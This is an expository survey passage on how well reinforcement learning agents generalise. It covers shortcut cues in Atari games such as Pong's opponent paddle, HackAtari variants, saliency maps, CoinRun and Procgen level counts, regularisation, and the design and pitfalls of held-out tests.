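Both agents did well with new starting angles, even though they had trained on only a few angles. The agent with more training cleared the whole level at least once from every angle except the horizontal, from which no agent could clear it, because Breakout has no gravity and a ball launched sideways bounces between the walls forever. The same agent had some trouble with vertical launches. It sometimes held the paddle exactly under the ball and hit it straight up repeatedly without making progress, which a human player would be unlikely to do.

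When only one brick was left, an agent needed a median of about 20 steps to clear it in some positions and about 400 in others. Longer training increased the number of bricks that the agent cleared quickly, but the slowest ones took as long as before. Foley and colleagues had expected a symmetrical pattern, since a brick on the left should be about as hard to hit as its mirror image on the right, but they found no obvious pattern. They suspected that the agents had learned to aim better in some parts of the board than in others, perhaps depending on how often a given brick had been the last one left in training.

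To test the tunnel requirement, Foley and colleagues took each brick in turn and removed all the others in its column, so that hitting the remaining brick would complete a tunnel. An agent that exploits tunnels should do this quickly anywhere on the board, but the median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. Whatever the board looked like, the agent with less training kept sending the ball to the right-hand side, and the other kept sending it to the centre column. The researchers therefore rejected the hypothesis that these agents exploit tunnels in general.

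The failure is consistent with what people saw DQN do. An agent with a habit of hitting one column will dig a tunnel there, and the tunnel will look planned. Foley and colleagues' result shows that an agent can score nearly the maximum without the skill that observers might infer from its play. It doesn't prove that DQN had no such plan, because they tested only two agents, neither of them DQN. In the angle test, by contrast, the agents showed an ability that their ordinary scores couldn't have established either.

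### Playing Pong without watching the ball

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down, and the first to 21 points wins. It is probably the simplest Atari game, and it was not obvious that an agent could win it for the wrong reasons. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) discovered a shortcut in Pong by building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers.

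The tree for Pong mostly compared the height of the agent's own paddle with the height of the opponent's paddle, and made little use of the ball's position. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. The heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation of more than 0.99.

Let b be the height of the ball and e the height of the opponent's paddle. In the training environment M, e is nearly always close to b, so a policy π_e that follows the opponent's paddle chooses almost the same actions as a policy π_b that follows the ball:

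J_M(π_e) ≈ J_M(π_b)

Training gives equal reward to a policy that tracks the ball and one that tracks the paddle, so it doesn't favor tracking the ball. The paddle may even be the better signal, because the ball flickers on the screen. Testing the agent again in the training environment M can't show which policy it learned, because both earn the same reward there.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it playing as usual. The ball was as easy to see as before, yet agents trained on ordinary Pong fell to the level of random play, including both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks that learned from the screen. When Delfosse and colleagues retrained the readable agents with the opponent removed from their list of objects, the agents could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden, so playing well does not require seeing it.

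An agent might fail when the opponent's paddle is missing simply because its network has always seen two paddles. A better test keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving after it returns the ball. Its paddle then stays where it hit the ball while b continues to change, so π_e goes to the wrong place and π_b does not. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates this version by changing the original game's memory as it runs. Finding the right value to change took some work, because the game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places and overwrites any change to the wrong one at the next step.

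PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 points there and −12.6 against the opponent that freezes. Agents trained on the frozen-opponent version averaged 18.1 on it, so that version is no harder to learn. This comparison makes the Pong result convincing. We know which cue the readable agents used and that it normally predicts the ball's position, and breaking that connection makes agents play badly in a version they could have learned to win. The evidence about the ordinary networks is less direct because nobody can read their rule, but their failures match what we would expect if they used the same shortcut.

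### Maps of what the agent looks at

Before these tests, another common method, the importance map, had shown nothing wrong with the Pong networks. An importance map, also called a saliency or attention map, colours the parts of the screen that most affect the network's output. The maps for the Pong agents highlighted both paddles and the ball, the objects a good player would watch. But such a map doesn't show how the network uses each object. The opponent's paddle is highlighted whether the agent is trying to hit the ball past it or using it to find the ball.

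Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that 11 papers had used saliency maps to support 46 claims about agents' behaviour. The papers always took the highlighted areas as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 of the claims they also proposed an explanation of what it had learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

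Atrey and colleagues also used Toybox to test the claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in Breakout. In one frame, the saliency map strongly highlighted the gap in the bricks, as the claim would predict. If the claim were right, the map should also highlight a gap in another position. They reflected the wall of bricks so that the gap was on the other side, and in another version they reflected the ball and paddle too. The highlighting did not move with the gap in either version.

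Part of the trouble is that the software behind many of these maps blurs or masks a small area of the screen and measures how much the network's output changes. This can produce pictures that the game would never show, and the network's response to them may have little to do with how it plays. If researchers edit the state of the game instead, the game renders the changed screen itself. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to suggest hypotheses and then stating them in a form that an experiment could refute. For example, "the bricks light up because the agent has learned to identify a partial tunnel, so it will steer the ball there" makes a prediction for every position of the tunnel.

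More recently, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined the two methods. It measures how agents' attention develops during training and tests their robustness in Breakout by changing the colours of the bricks, or of the wall and score display, after every million training steps.

### Why make the game easier?

Pong might have been an exception, so Blüml and colleagues looked for similar failures in other games. They used an expanded HackAtari with more than 224 variants of 33 games, most meant to be as easy as the original or easier. In one version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stand still. In a version of Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to rescue her joey, there are no monkeys or falling coconuts.

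Earlier studies had mostly tested agents on harder versions of their games, where the added difficulty could explain a drop in score, since a person's score might fall too. Added difficulty can't explain a drop on an easier version, so the policy must have depended on something in the original game that a good player doesn't need.

Blüml and colleagues tested six types of agent on 17 games and 32 variants. The agents were PPO, DQN, three descendants of DQN, and IMPALA, which runs many copies of the agent in parallel to gather experience. They had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions, meaning that the game repeated the previous action with probability 0.25. Each agent then played 30 episodes in each condition with learning switched off. The tests also used sticky actions, along with random idle moves, so an agent couldn't rely on a memorised sequence of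 button presses.

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculated the relative change in score after subtracting what random play achieves:

change = [(V − R_V) − (O − R_O)] / |O − R_O|

Here O and V are the agent's scores on the original and the variant, and R_O and R_V are the scores of random play on each. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 on both versions. PPO scored 18 on the original and −15 against the opponent that freezes, so its advantage over random play shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%. IMPALA's score fell from 9 to 6, a change of only −10% in its advantage. IMPALA was the weaker player on ordinary Pong, but it evidently relied much less on the opponent's paddle.

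### The comparison with people

Blüml and colleagues also needed to check that their variants were easy for people. They recruited players online and assigned each of them one of 15 games. The players practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes while being recorded, and then played a variant for 15 minutes. They received a fixed payment and a bonus for high scores. The study was completed by 160 people, but the paper gives the number analysed as 128 in its description of the method and 134 in its results.

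People did better on the variant than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant changed the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its advantage over random play in 10 of the 15 games, and the other types of agent generally did even worse. The table gives scores for seven of the games, first on the original and then on the variant.

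| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after returning the ball | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
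| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Some of these drops in score are surprising. A PPO agent that plays Breakout far better than the human participants becomes almost useless if the paddle and ball turn red, but turning all the bricks red does not hurt its performance (it scored 413). In Freeway, most of the agents could cross between moving cars but scored close to zero when the cars were parked.

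The human half of the comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because most participants were not good at these games. On ordinary Pong they lost by about 15 points on average, and PPO's very poor result on the variant was only slightly worse than theirs. In Boxing they scored below random play on both versions, so their "improvement" means very little. The measure is each player's score relative to their own earlier score, so it can indicate how well they adapted but not who played better. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge this.

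Everyone also played the original first, so they had practised for about half an hour before they reached the variant. This could have raised their scores even if the variant was no easier. Tiredness would have had the opposite effect, and Blüml and colleagues suggest it as one reason for the fall in Ms. Pac-Man. Having half the players start with the variant would have helped to separate these effects. Practice is unlikely to explain large improvements such as the fivefold increase in Kangaroo, but practice or chance could easily explain the small ones in Breakout and Space Invaders.

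People had two further advantages. They could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variant, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. They also received instructions, and the sample screen for Freeway explains the game and then states that all the cars have stopped. Instructions matter most when the variant changes what a player should do. In River Raid, a flying game, the variant mostly prevents shooting and lets players earn points by dodging enemies instead. People can read this and adjust at once, but a PPO agent has no way to receive instructions.

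Because of these problems, the study measures the difference between people and agents only very roughly. The problems matter less for its main purpose, which was to rule out added difficulty as the reason for the agents' failures, because stationary cars are obviously easier to avoid than moving ones.

### Is every failure a shortcut?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, which goes further than their evidence. A lower score on an easier variant shows that the policy depended on something that changed, but not what that was. In Pong, the researchers found the cue and tested it separately, but they did not do this for most of the other variants.

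The behavior of agents in Kangaroo probably has a different explanation. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total than climbing up to the joey, so agents learn to stay there and punch. If the monkeys are removed, the agents have nothing to do. They correctly learned what the game rewards rather than misreading a cue. People who expected them to rescue the joey were relying on the story in the manual.

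In the first HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents directly on a version of Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts, and the agents still scored zero. The same happened in Donkey Kong without its barrels. People found both versions much easier than the originals, and every Donkey Kong player scored 50,000. For PPO they were harder to learn, because an agent that explores by trial and error rarely reaches the reward at the end of the climb. The argument from simplification therefore only works fully if an agent trained on the variant can master it. That was true of Pong, and also of Boxing with one arm disabled, where PPO agents trained on the original game fell from 90.9 to 1.9, but agents trained on the variant scored 82.2.

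The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man is not a simplification either. PPO's performance drops by about 98% there, compared with 37% for people, but a policy that had learned its way around one maze would fail in another even if it relied on no misleading cue. Such a failure is ordinary overfitting to a level, like that of the agents trained on 10 mazes in the previous section.

Changing a game's colours is a slightly different case. People recognise a ball whatever its colour because they have spent a lifetime seeing objects in different colours. An agent that has only seen one colour scheme has no evidence that colour is irrelevant, and in some games it matters. In Ms. Pac-Man, colour distinguishes the dangerous ghosts from the vulnerable ones. Kumaran and Hassabis similarly noted that people learn Breakout quickly because they already know how to bounce a ball off a wall. Comparing agents with people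 is a fair test of how each would cope with a change, but not of how well each learned from the same experience.

### Agents that lost less

Not all the agents did badly, since IMPALA's average across the variants stayed above the level of expert human players. It lost more than half its score in most games, but it had often started far above that level. In Breakout it fell from 303 to 76, while the professional tester used for comparison had scored only about 30. However, the tester's score came from the original game, and an expert would presumably do better on many of the easier variants, so "above human level" probably overstates IMPALA's performance.

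Nobody has established why IMPALA held up better. Blüml and colleagues suggest the cause may be its network, or the way it collects experience and updates its policy. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the PPO agents used a similar network, so the first explanation is hard to judge.

Testing an agent on a single variant can also be misleading. IMPALA did very well in Freeway when all the cars stood still. In a variant where the cars stop at the edge, it scored only 11, while PPO's score rose to 39. Testing just one of these variants would have led to the wrong conclusion about which agent could handle stationary traffic.

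Agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen, instead of the raw picture, also tended to lose less of their score. Colour changes hardly affected most of them. The readable agents that had exposed the Pong shortcut lost about 20% overall, the smallest loss of any type, and less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works still caused large losses, and none of the object-based agents scored anything in Kangaroo once its dangers were removed. Describing the objects removes some of the cues an agent could misuse, but the agent can still rely on the wrong object, as with the opponent's paddle in Pong.

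Researchers still use these tests. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested Breakout agents on all 25 combinations of five player colours and five brick colours. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on 13 original Atari games before testing them on HackAtari variants. *JAXtari* (2026) introduced a faster set of Atari-like games that researchers can edit directly. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may eventually overfit to the HackAtari variants, as they have to other popular benchmarks.

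All the agents in the HackAtari study learned from scratch and trained on one game each. Training on one version of Pong doesn't reward a policy for being able to play another, and its failures are weak evidence about the general models of 2026, which learn from a huge range of material before anyone gives them a game. Such models can also be tested differently. *Play to Generalize* (2025) took a model that handles text and images, trained it on a Snake game and a rotation puzzle, and then tested it on seven Atari games, so even the original version of Breakout was a held-out environment.

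## How held-out environments are built and what they measure

A held-out test needs environments that differ from the training ones but pose the same task. Researchers usually generate them with a single program that can produce many versions of a game or simulator. Kirk and colleagues describe such a family of versions as a contextual Markov decision process, which is an ordinary MDP plus a context c that determines which version the agent is in. The context may be a random seed, a level number or a list of physical parameters, and it can change between episodes but not during one.

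Each context c defines an MDP, M_c. These MDPs share the same actions, but their starting states, transitions, rewards and observations can depend on c. In the first section's grid, the context would be the goal's position. Kirk and colleagues also give a medical example, where the context is the patient. Patients react differently to the same treatment, so a program that has learned from some patients has to generalise to treat new ones.

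Let p(c) be the probability of each context. The average return of a policy π on a set of contexts C is

J_C(π) = Σ p(c) × J_(M_c)(π) / Σ p(c), with both sums over the contexts c in C

If all the contexts are equally likely, this is just the mean of the returns. The researcher chooses a training set C_train and a test set C_test, and the generalisation gap from the first section becomes

gap(π) = J_(C_train)(π) − J_(C_test)(π)

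The definition doesn't require the contexts to have anything in common. In a family where experience of some contexts is useless in all the others, an agent could do well on the test set only by luck. Most benchmarks avoid this by drawing the training and test contexts from the same distribution, as supervised learning does. That isn't possible when an agent trains in a simulator and then has to control a real robot.

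### The procedure

A typical held-out test goes like this:

1. Build a generator that turns a context into a playable environment.
2. Choose the training and test contexts before training starts.
3. Train the agent on the training contexts only, usually with a random one for each episode.
4. Freeze the policy, so that nothing it meets from now on can change it.
5. Run the frozen policy on both sets, with enough episodes for reliable averages.
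6. Repeat everything with new random seeds, and report both averages and their spread.

Step 4 separates this test from the generalised environments of Whiteson and colleagues, where the agent keeps learning in each new environment. A benchmark based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games fell between the two. According to Cobbe and colleagues, agents could practise on the test levels for up to a million steps, so a good score could reflect fast learning as well as generalisation.

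Researchers need both averages because the same test score can have different causes. An agent that solves 70% of new levels has memorised a good deal if it solves 98% of its training levels, but if it solves only 70% of those too, it has not learned to play very well.

### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin, which is always at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. Each level's seed determines its difficulty, layout and obstacles.

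Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight agents each had a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth had a new random level in every episode. Each score is an average over 10,000 episodes. They repeated the experiment five times with new training sets, and also ran it with two neural networks, the three-layer network from DQN and a deeper one from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

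| Training levels | DQN network, training | DQN network, test | IMPALA network, training | IMPALA network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks complete almost all of those levels but fail a third of new ones. Choosing among the DQN network's agents by training score would select the one with the lowest test score. Training scores are also a poor guide to choosing between the networks, because with 500 levels the two are about one percentage point apart in training and ten points apart on new levels.

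The ninth agent saw roughly 2 million levels, once each. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times. The agent with 100 levels had enough practice to learn what to do at each point of each level. For the agent with 16,000, learning rules that work in many levels, such as jumping when an obstacle is close, was a much better use of its limited experience.

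### Why the training score can fall

In the DQN network's results, the training score falls by about ten points as the number of levels grows, while the test score rises by more than 20. A short argument shows why we should expect both. Suppose the researcher draws n training levels at random, and training finds the policy π̂ with the highest average return on them. Let J_D(π) be a policy's average return over all possible levels. For any policy chosen in advance, the average on the training levels is an unbiased estimate of J_D(π). But training chooses its policy after seeing the levels, so

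E[J_train(π̂)] ≥ max J_D(π) ≥ E[J_D(π̂)]

The expected training score is at least as high as the best achievable average over all levels because of the maximisation bias that also arises in tuning hyperparameters. The policy that scores best on a small sample tends to be partly lucky. The expected test score is no higher than the best achievable average, because no policy can do better over all levels than the best one. As n grows, luck matters less, so the training score tends to fall and the test score tends to rise until they meet.

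The argument depends on training always finding the best policy for its levels, which real algorithms often fail to do. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with coins scattered over many platforms. The training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, consistent with the argument, but then rose to 15.2 with about 410,000. The test score rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.2. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the recovery in the training score to an implicit curriculum. A large set includes easy levels where the agent can learn skills it needs in the hard ones, so adding levels can improve its score even on the training levels.

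The number of levels needed to close the gap varies a lot between games. In a third environment, the agent navigated random mazes and saw only the 9 by 9 cells around it. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of the training mazes and 87% of the test mazes, and the gap disappeared only at around 128,000 training mazes. In the earlier maze experiments, where agents could see the whole map, 10,000 were enough.

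### Procgen

Results from CoinRun might not have applied to other games, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They recommend training on 500 levels for 200 million steps, or on 200 easier levels for 25 million steps if computing power is limited. Agents are then tested on the full range of levels, which is so large that including the training levels hardly affects the result.

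Agents were trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, they overfitted strongly to small sets, and closing the gap between their performance on training levels and on new levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In a few games, the gap with 500 training levels was fairly small, but only because the agents played badly on both training and new levels. Larger networks did better on new levels, and the small DQN network almost completely failed to learn.

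Another experiment imitated how agents usually train on Atari games. Each agent played a fixed sequence of levels, moving to the next when it completed one and returning to the first when it failed. In most games, the agents learned to complete the first several levels, and their training scores suggested steady progress. But when Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

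Procgen's levels are public, so a designer can tailor an algorithm to the 16 games even without training on the test levels. To guard against this, the organisers of a 2020 competition built four more games to evaluate the submitted algorithms, as *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes. They hid these games from the designers and held out levels from the agents, so their test covered both environment overfitting and data overfitting.

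### Regularisation

Before CoinRun, reinforcement learning researchers seldom used regularisation, a set of standard techniques for reducing overfitting in supervised learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this was because regularisation appears to have no effect when the training and test environments are the same. If so, same-environment testing led researchers to neglect useful methods, as well as inflating their scores.

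Cobbe and colleagues tried four of these techniques on agents with 500 CoinRun levels:

- L2 regularisation penalises large weights in the network, which discourages it from fitting every detail.
- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't depend on any small group of them.
- Data augmentation alters the images the agent sees. Here it covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours.
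- Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, using statistics from whichever batch of experience it is processing.

Dropout, L2 regularisation, data augmentation and batch normalisation each improved the results on new levels, though dropout helped less than L2 regularisation. Combining the last three was only slightly better than using one of them alone, so they may all address much the same problem.

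Randomness during training helped more than any of these techniques. Cobbe and colleagues either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded the agent for keeping its choices varied. By contrast, random starts and sticky actions raised test scores only a little in the earlier maze experiments. The CoinRun agents with added randomness also learned more slowly, so they trained for 512 million steps, twice as many as those with L2 regularisation. Cobbe and colleagues expect the benefit to differ considerably between environments.

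The strengths of L2 regularisation and dropout were chosen by comparing test scores in CoinRun, so these settings may suit that game better than others.

### Game modes on the Atari console

Whoever writes a level generator decides what to vary, and those decisions affect the result. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, avoided this by using variants already in the original Atari cartridges. Many games had switches for modes and difficulty levels, which their designers had added decades earlier to entertain people.

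Farebrother and colleagues used 13 versions of four games, including the four defaults. They trained DQN on the default version of each game for 50 million frames, froze it, and ran it for 100 episodes on each of the game's other versions. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each variant for the same number of frames. The table gives average scores over five runs for six of the nine variants.

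| Game and change | Trained on the default game | Trained on the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: more and faster vehicles | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway: vehicles change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout: bricks hidden until the ball hits them | 43 | 68 |
| Space Invaders: shields move from side to side | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: aliens hidden until hit | 179 | 518 |

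As with Pong in the previous section, comparing the transferred agents with agents trained on the variant shows whether the variant was just harder. In Space Invaders, DQN could clearly have learned to do much better with moving shields. In another Freeway variant, with faster traffic and a harsher penalty for collisions, agents trained on the variant also scored zero, so the transferred agents' failure there is uninformative. The results for Breakout and the first Freeway variant are also weak evidence, because the scores of agents trained on those variants differed greatly between runs.

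The main drawback of game modes is that there are few of them. The Atari platform has 414 versions of 48 games, an average of fewer than nine per game, so researchers can't get hundreds of training levels from a game's modes. HackAtari later added many more variants.

Farebrother and colleagues also found that L2 regularisation and dropout helped DQN learn more general features. When they continued training a regularised network on a new variant, it needed considerably less experience to learn to play.

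### Interpolation and extrapolation

CoinRun's training and test levels come from the same distribution, so the test shows how well an agent copes with more of the same. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues wanted to know what happens further away as well. They used six standard control tasks, including Mountain Car and two simulated walking or hopping robots, and varied physical parameters that affect how the system moves. Each task had three versions:

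- In the deterministic version, every parameter keeps its usual value.
- In the random version, each episode draws every parameter from a range around its usual value.
- In the extreme version, each episode draws every parameter from just below or just above that range.

An agent trained on the random version can be tested on new draws from it, which measures interpolation, or on the extreme version, which measures extrapolation. Suppose a task has two parameters, and the random version keeps both between 80% and 120% of normal. The extreme version might draw each of them from 50–80% or 120–150%. Neither version would include an environment with one parameter at 60% and the other at 100%, because the extreme version moves both parameters outside the training range at once. The extreme version therefore tests only the four corners of the parameter space.

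The researchers compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and A2C, with versions designed to generalise. EPOpt trains mainly on the environments where the agent currently does worst. RL² gives the agent a memory to work out which environment it is in and adapt. The ordinary algorithms generalised better overall. They interpolated fairly well after simply training on varied environments, but extrapolation was harder. EPOpt helped only when combined with PPO, on tasks with continuous actions and with one of the two network designs. RL² was difficult to train and never matched the others with the same resources, so its poor result may partly reflect limited training.

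### Seeds and natural images

The amount of variety an agent needs also depends on what it observes. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the Thrower experiment in the first section, found that about ten training seeds were enough in Acrobot and five in Thrower. When they made Thrower slightly harder by adding four more boxes and telling the agent which one to aim at, agents overfitted even with 100 seeds.

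In the pole-balancing task, agents that received four numbers describing the cart and pole showed no overfitting, but agents that learned from images overfit, even though the physics was identical.

Simulated images are much simpler than photographs or handwriting, so Zhang and colleagues built a task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The agent starts at the centre of a hidden image, uncovers a small window with each move, and earns a reward when it names the digit correctly. A gap remained even with 10,000 training images. It was larger than for a program that saw each image whole, probably because the agent can uncover the same image in many ways. The handful of seeds that is enough in a simple simulator therefore doesn't indicate how many examples an agent would need with real images.

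### Dangerous failures

Average return can hide the difference between a harmless failure and a disaster. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, used a 5 by 5 grid with one goal and one cell of lava. Reaching the goal earns 1, touching the lava earns −1, and running out of time earns 0. If an agent solves a share s of the test levels and ends in the lava in a share k, then

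average return = s − k

For example, an agent that solves 80% of levels and falls into the lava in the other 20% averages 0.6. An agent that solves 60% and runs out of time in the rest also averages 0.6. If the lava stood for something like a car crash, nobody would consider the two agents equally good. Kenton and colleagues therefore reported the share of levels solved (s) and the share ending in catastrophe (k) separately, and treated running out of time as an acceptable failure.

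DQN agents trained on 1,000 grids still moved into the lava on some unseen grids. Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train nine networks separately and average their estimates of each action's value, so that one network's mistake would have less influence. The other was a blocker, a separate network that learned from past accidents to predict which actions would lead straight into the lava. If it predicted an accident, the agent had to take its next-best action. Both remedies reduced accidents, even with few training grids. However, with more than 100 training grids, agents with only a blocker solved fewer levels than plain DQN, probably because the blocker was too cautious.

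The remedies worked less well in a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only obstacle. Kenton and colleagues trained groups of five PPO agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. Combining the five agents' choices did not significantly reduce accidents. On the grid, a dangerous move leads to the lava at once, but in CoinRun the character may land in it several steps after a bad jump and can't change course in mid-air. OATML, the Oxford research group that did the work, suggests in a blog post that combining agents can also produce an incoherent sequence of actions, because different agents in effect decide at different moments.

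The five agents were still useful for predicting accidents. When their value estimates for a situation disagreed, an accident was more likely, so the program could alert a person to step in. This signal helped most when the agents had trained on only ten levels and the accident was one step away. It helped less ten steps before the accident, when there might still have been time to prevent it.

Like a test in the training environment, a held-out test can be too short to reveal rare accidents. If an agent has no accidents on 1,000 randomly drawn levels, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

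### How far the gap has closed

With enough training levels, agents can close the gap between training and test performance completely, as they did in CoinRun. Generalising from a few hundred levels is harder, and researchers have made real but incomplete progress on it. They still commonly use the easier version of Procgen. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning*, from August 2026, follows the standard protocol of training on levels 0 to 199 and testing on levels from 200 onwards.

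To combine results from different games, researchers rescale scores so that 0 is roughly uninformed play and 1 is the best possible score. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) raised the average score on test levels from 0.42 to 0.64 after training on 200 levels. Their agent saw the last 16 frames of the game instead of one and used a larger network that could look for patterns across time. The remaining shortfall of 0.36 is not the generalisation gap, because an agent may also fall short of a perfect score on the levels it trained on. A similar but smaller upgrade to PPO did not help overall and made the agent worse in some games.

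Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, removed most of one large layer from the IMPALA network through a programming mistake and found that the agent still played well. This led them to average each of the network's feature maps (grids recording where it detects a given pattern) down to a single number before that layer. The largest version of their network scored 17% higher on test levels than the IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. On the 200 easy training levels, the IMPALA network was only slightly behind, so a same-environment test would not have shown most of the improvement. Trumpp and colleagues think averaging helps because it makes the network less sensitive to the exact position of objects on the screen.

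An average over 16 games can also hide games in which agents don't generalise at all. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared PPO agents in eight Procgen games with a policy that chooses actions at random. The clearest failure was in Heist, which gives 10 points for completing a level and nothing otherwise. After 25 million steps, agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels, completing about 69% of them, while random play scored 3.54. On new levels the agents averaged 3.00, about the same as random play at 3.15.

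Keshari also found that test scores can depend heavily on whether the evaluator samples actions according to the policy's probabilities or always takes the most probable one. In the game Miner, the same agents averaged 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 without it, while random play scored 1.17. This is possibly because an agent that always takes the most probable action can repeat the same mistake until time runs out. In Fruitbot, however, always taking the most probable action scored better.

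How agents select actions also affects the gap between their scores on training and held-out levels. After eight million steps in Heist, the gap was 1.54 when agents drew actions at random from their policies and 0.71 when they always took the most probable action. The agents with the smaller gap scored below random play on both sets of levels, so the smaller gap is not a sign of better generalization.

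Keshari checked the published code of 12 Procgen projects and found that 11 tested on held-out levels. All 11 drew actions at random for the relevant type of agent, but nine did not set this explicitly in their evaluation code. Six also reported running averages collected during training, which mix scores from several versions of the policy and so don't describe any single frozen agent. Keshari recommends testing a fixed policy, stating how it chooses actions, and reporting the scores of random play on training and held-out levels, which take only minutes to measure.

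Keshari's agents were fairly weak, and most trained for only eight million steps. But other agents probably fail in Heist too, since the test scores in the original Procgen paper were also close to those of random play.

Other researchers have trained agents on far more varied tasks. For *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks, in which the agent uses motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. They tested the agent on 74 hand-designed levels, including versions of pole balancing, Lunar Lander and pinball. The generator could in principle have produced these levels, but they are not typical of its output, so this is a harder test than Procgen's.

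After five billion steps, the agent could solve most of the small hand-made levels, which it had not trained on. It solved fewer of the medium-sized ones, and its progress on the large ones was slow and uneven. Matthews and colleagues suspect that many of the large random levels were impossible, which left the agent with less to learn from.

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) found in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* that ordinary PPO stopped improving on Kinetix before ten billion steps. They traced this kind of plateau to updates that change the policy too much based on too little experience. When they collected experience from more than a million copies of the environment at once, PPO kept improving for a trillion steps.

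## What a held-out test can miss

Held-out tests expose a lot of memorisation, but they can still mislead. An agent may fail because it cannot tell which environment it is in, or succeed by exploiting a regularity that the new levels share with the training levels.

### When no single policy could do well

Alex Irpan and Xingyou Song propose in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a fair test should have a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Supervised learning meets this condition automatically because each picture has one correct label, so a single function can label them all correctly. CoinRun's changing background textures also meet it, since they don't affect what the character should do.

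Researchers often vary gravity or friction in simulated robot tasks, where the agent typically observes only the position and speed of each joint. Gravity affects how those speeds change, but a single observation doesn't show how strong it is. A policy that uses only the current observation therefore has to respond to the same observation in the same way in low and high gravity, even if the best actions differ.

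Suppose a robot has to jump onto a platform, and low and high gravity are equally likely. A weak jump earns 1 in low gravity and 0 in high gravity, a strong jump does the reverse, and a medium jump earns 0.7 in both. If the robot can't detect gravity, it can't average more than 0.7, which is 0.3 less than it could earn if it could. The generalisation gap is also misleading. A robot that trains only in low gravity learns the weak jump and scores 1 in training, but averages 0.5 when tested in both conditions. If it trains in both, it scores 0.7 in training and in the test, so the gap disappears even though the robot still can't detect gravity.

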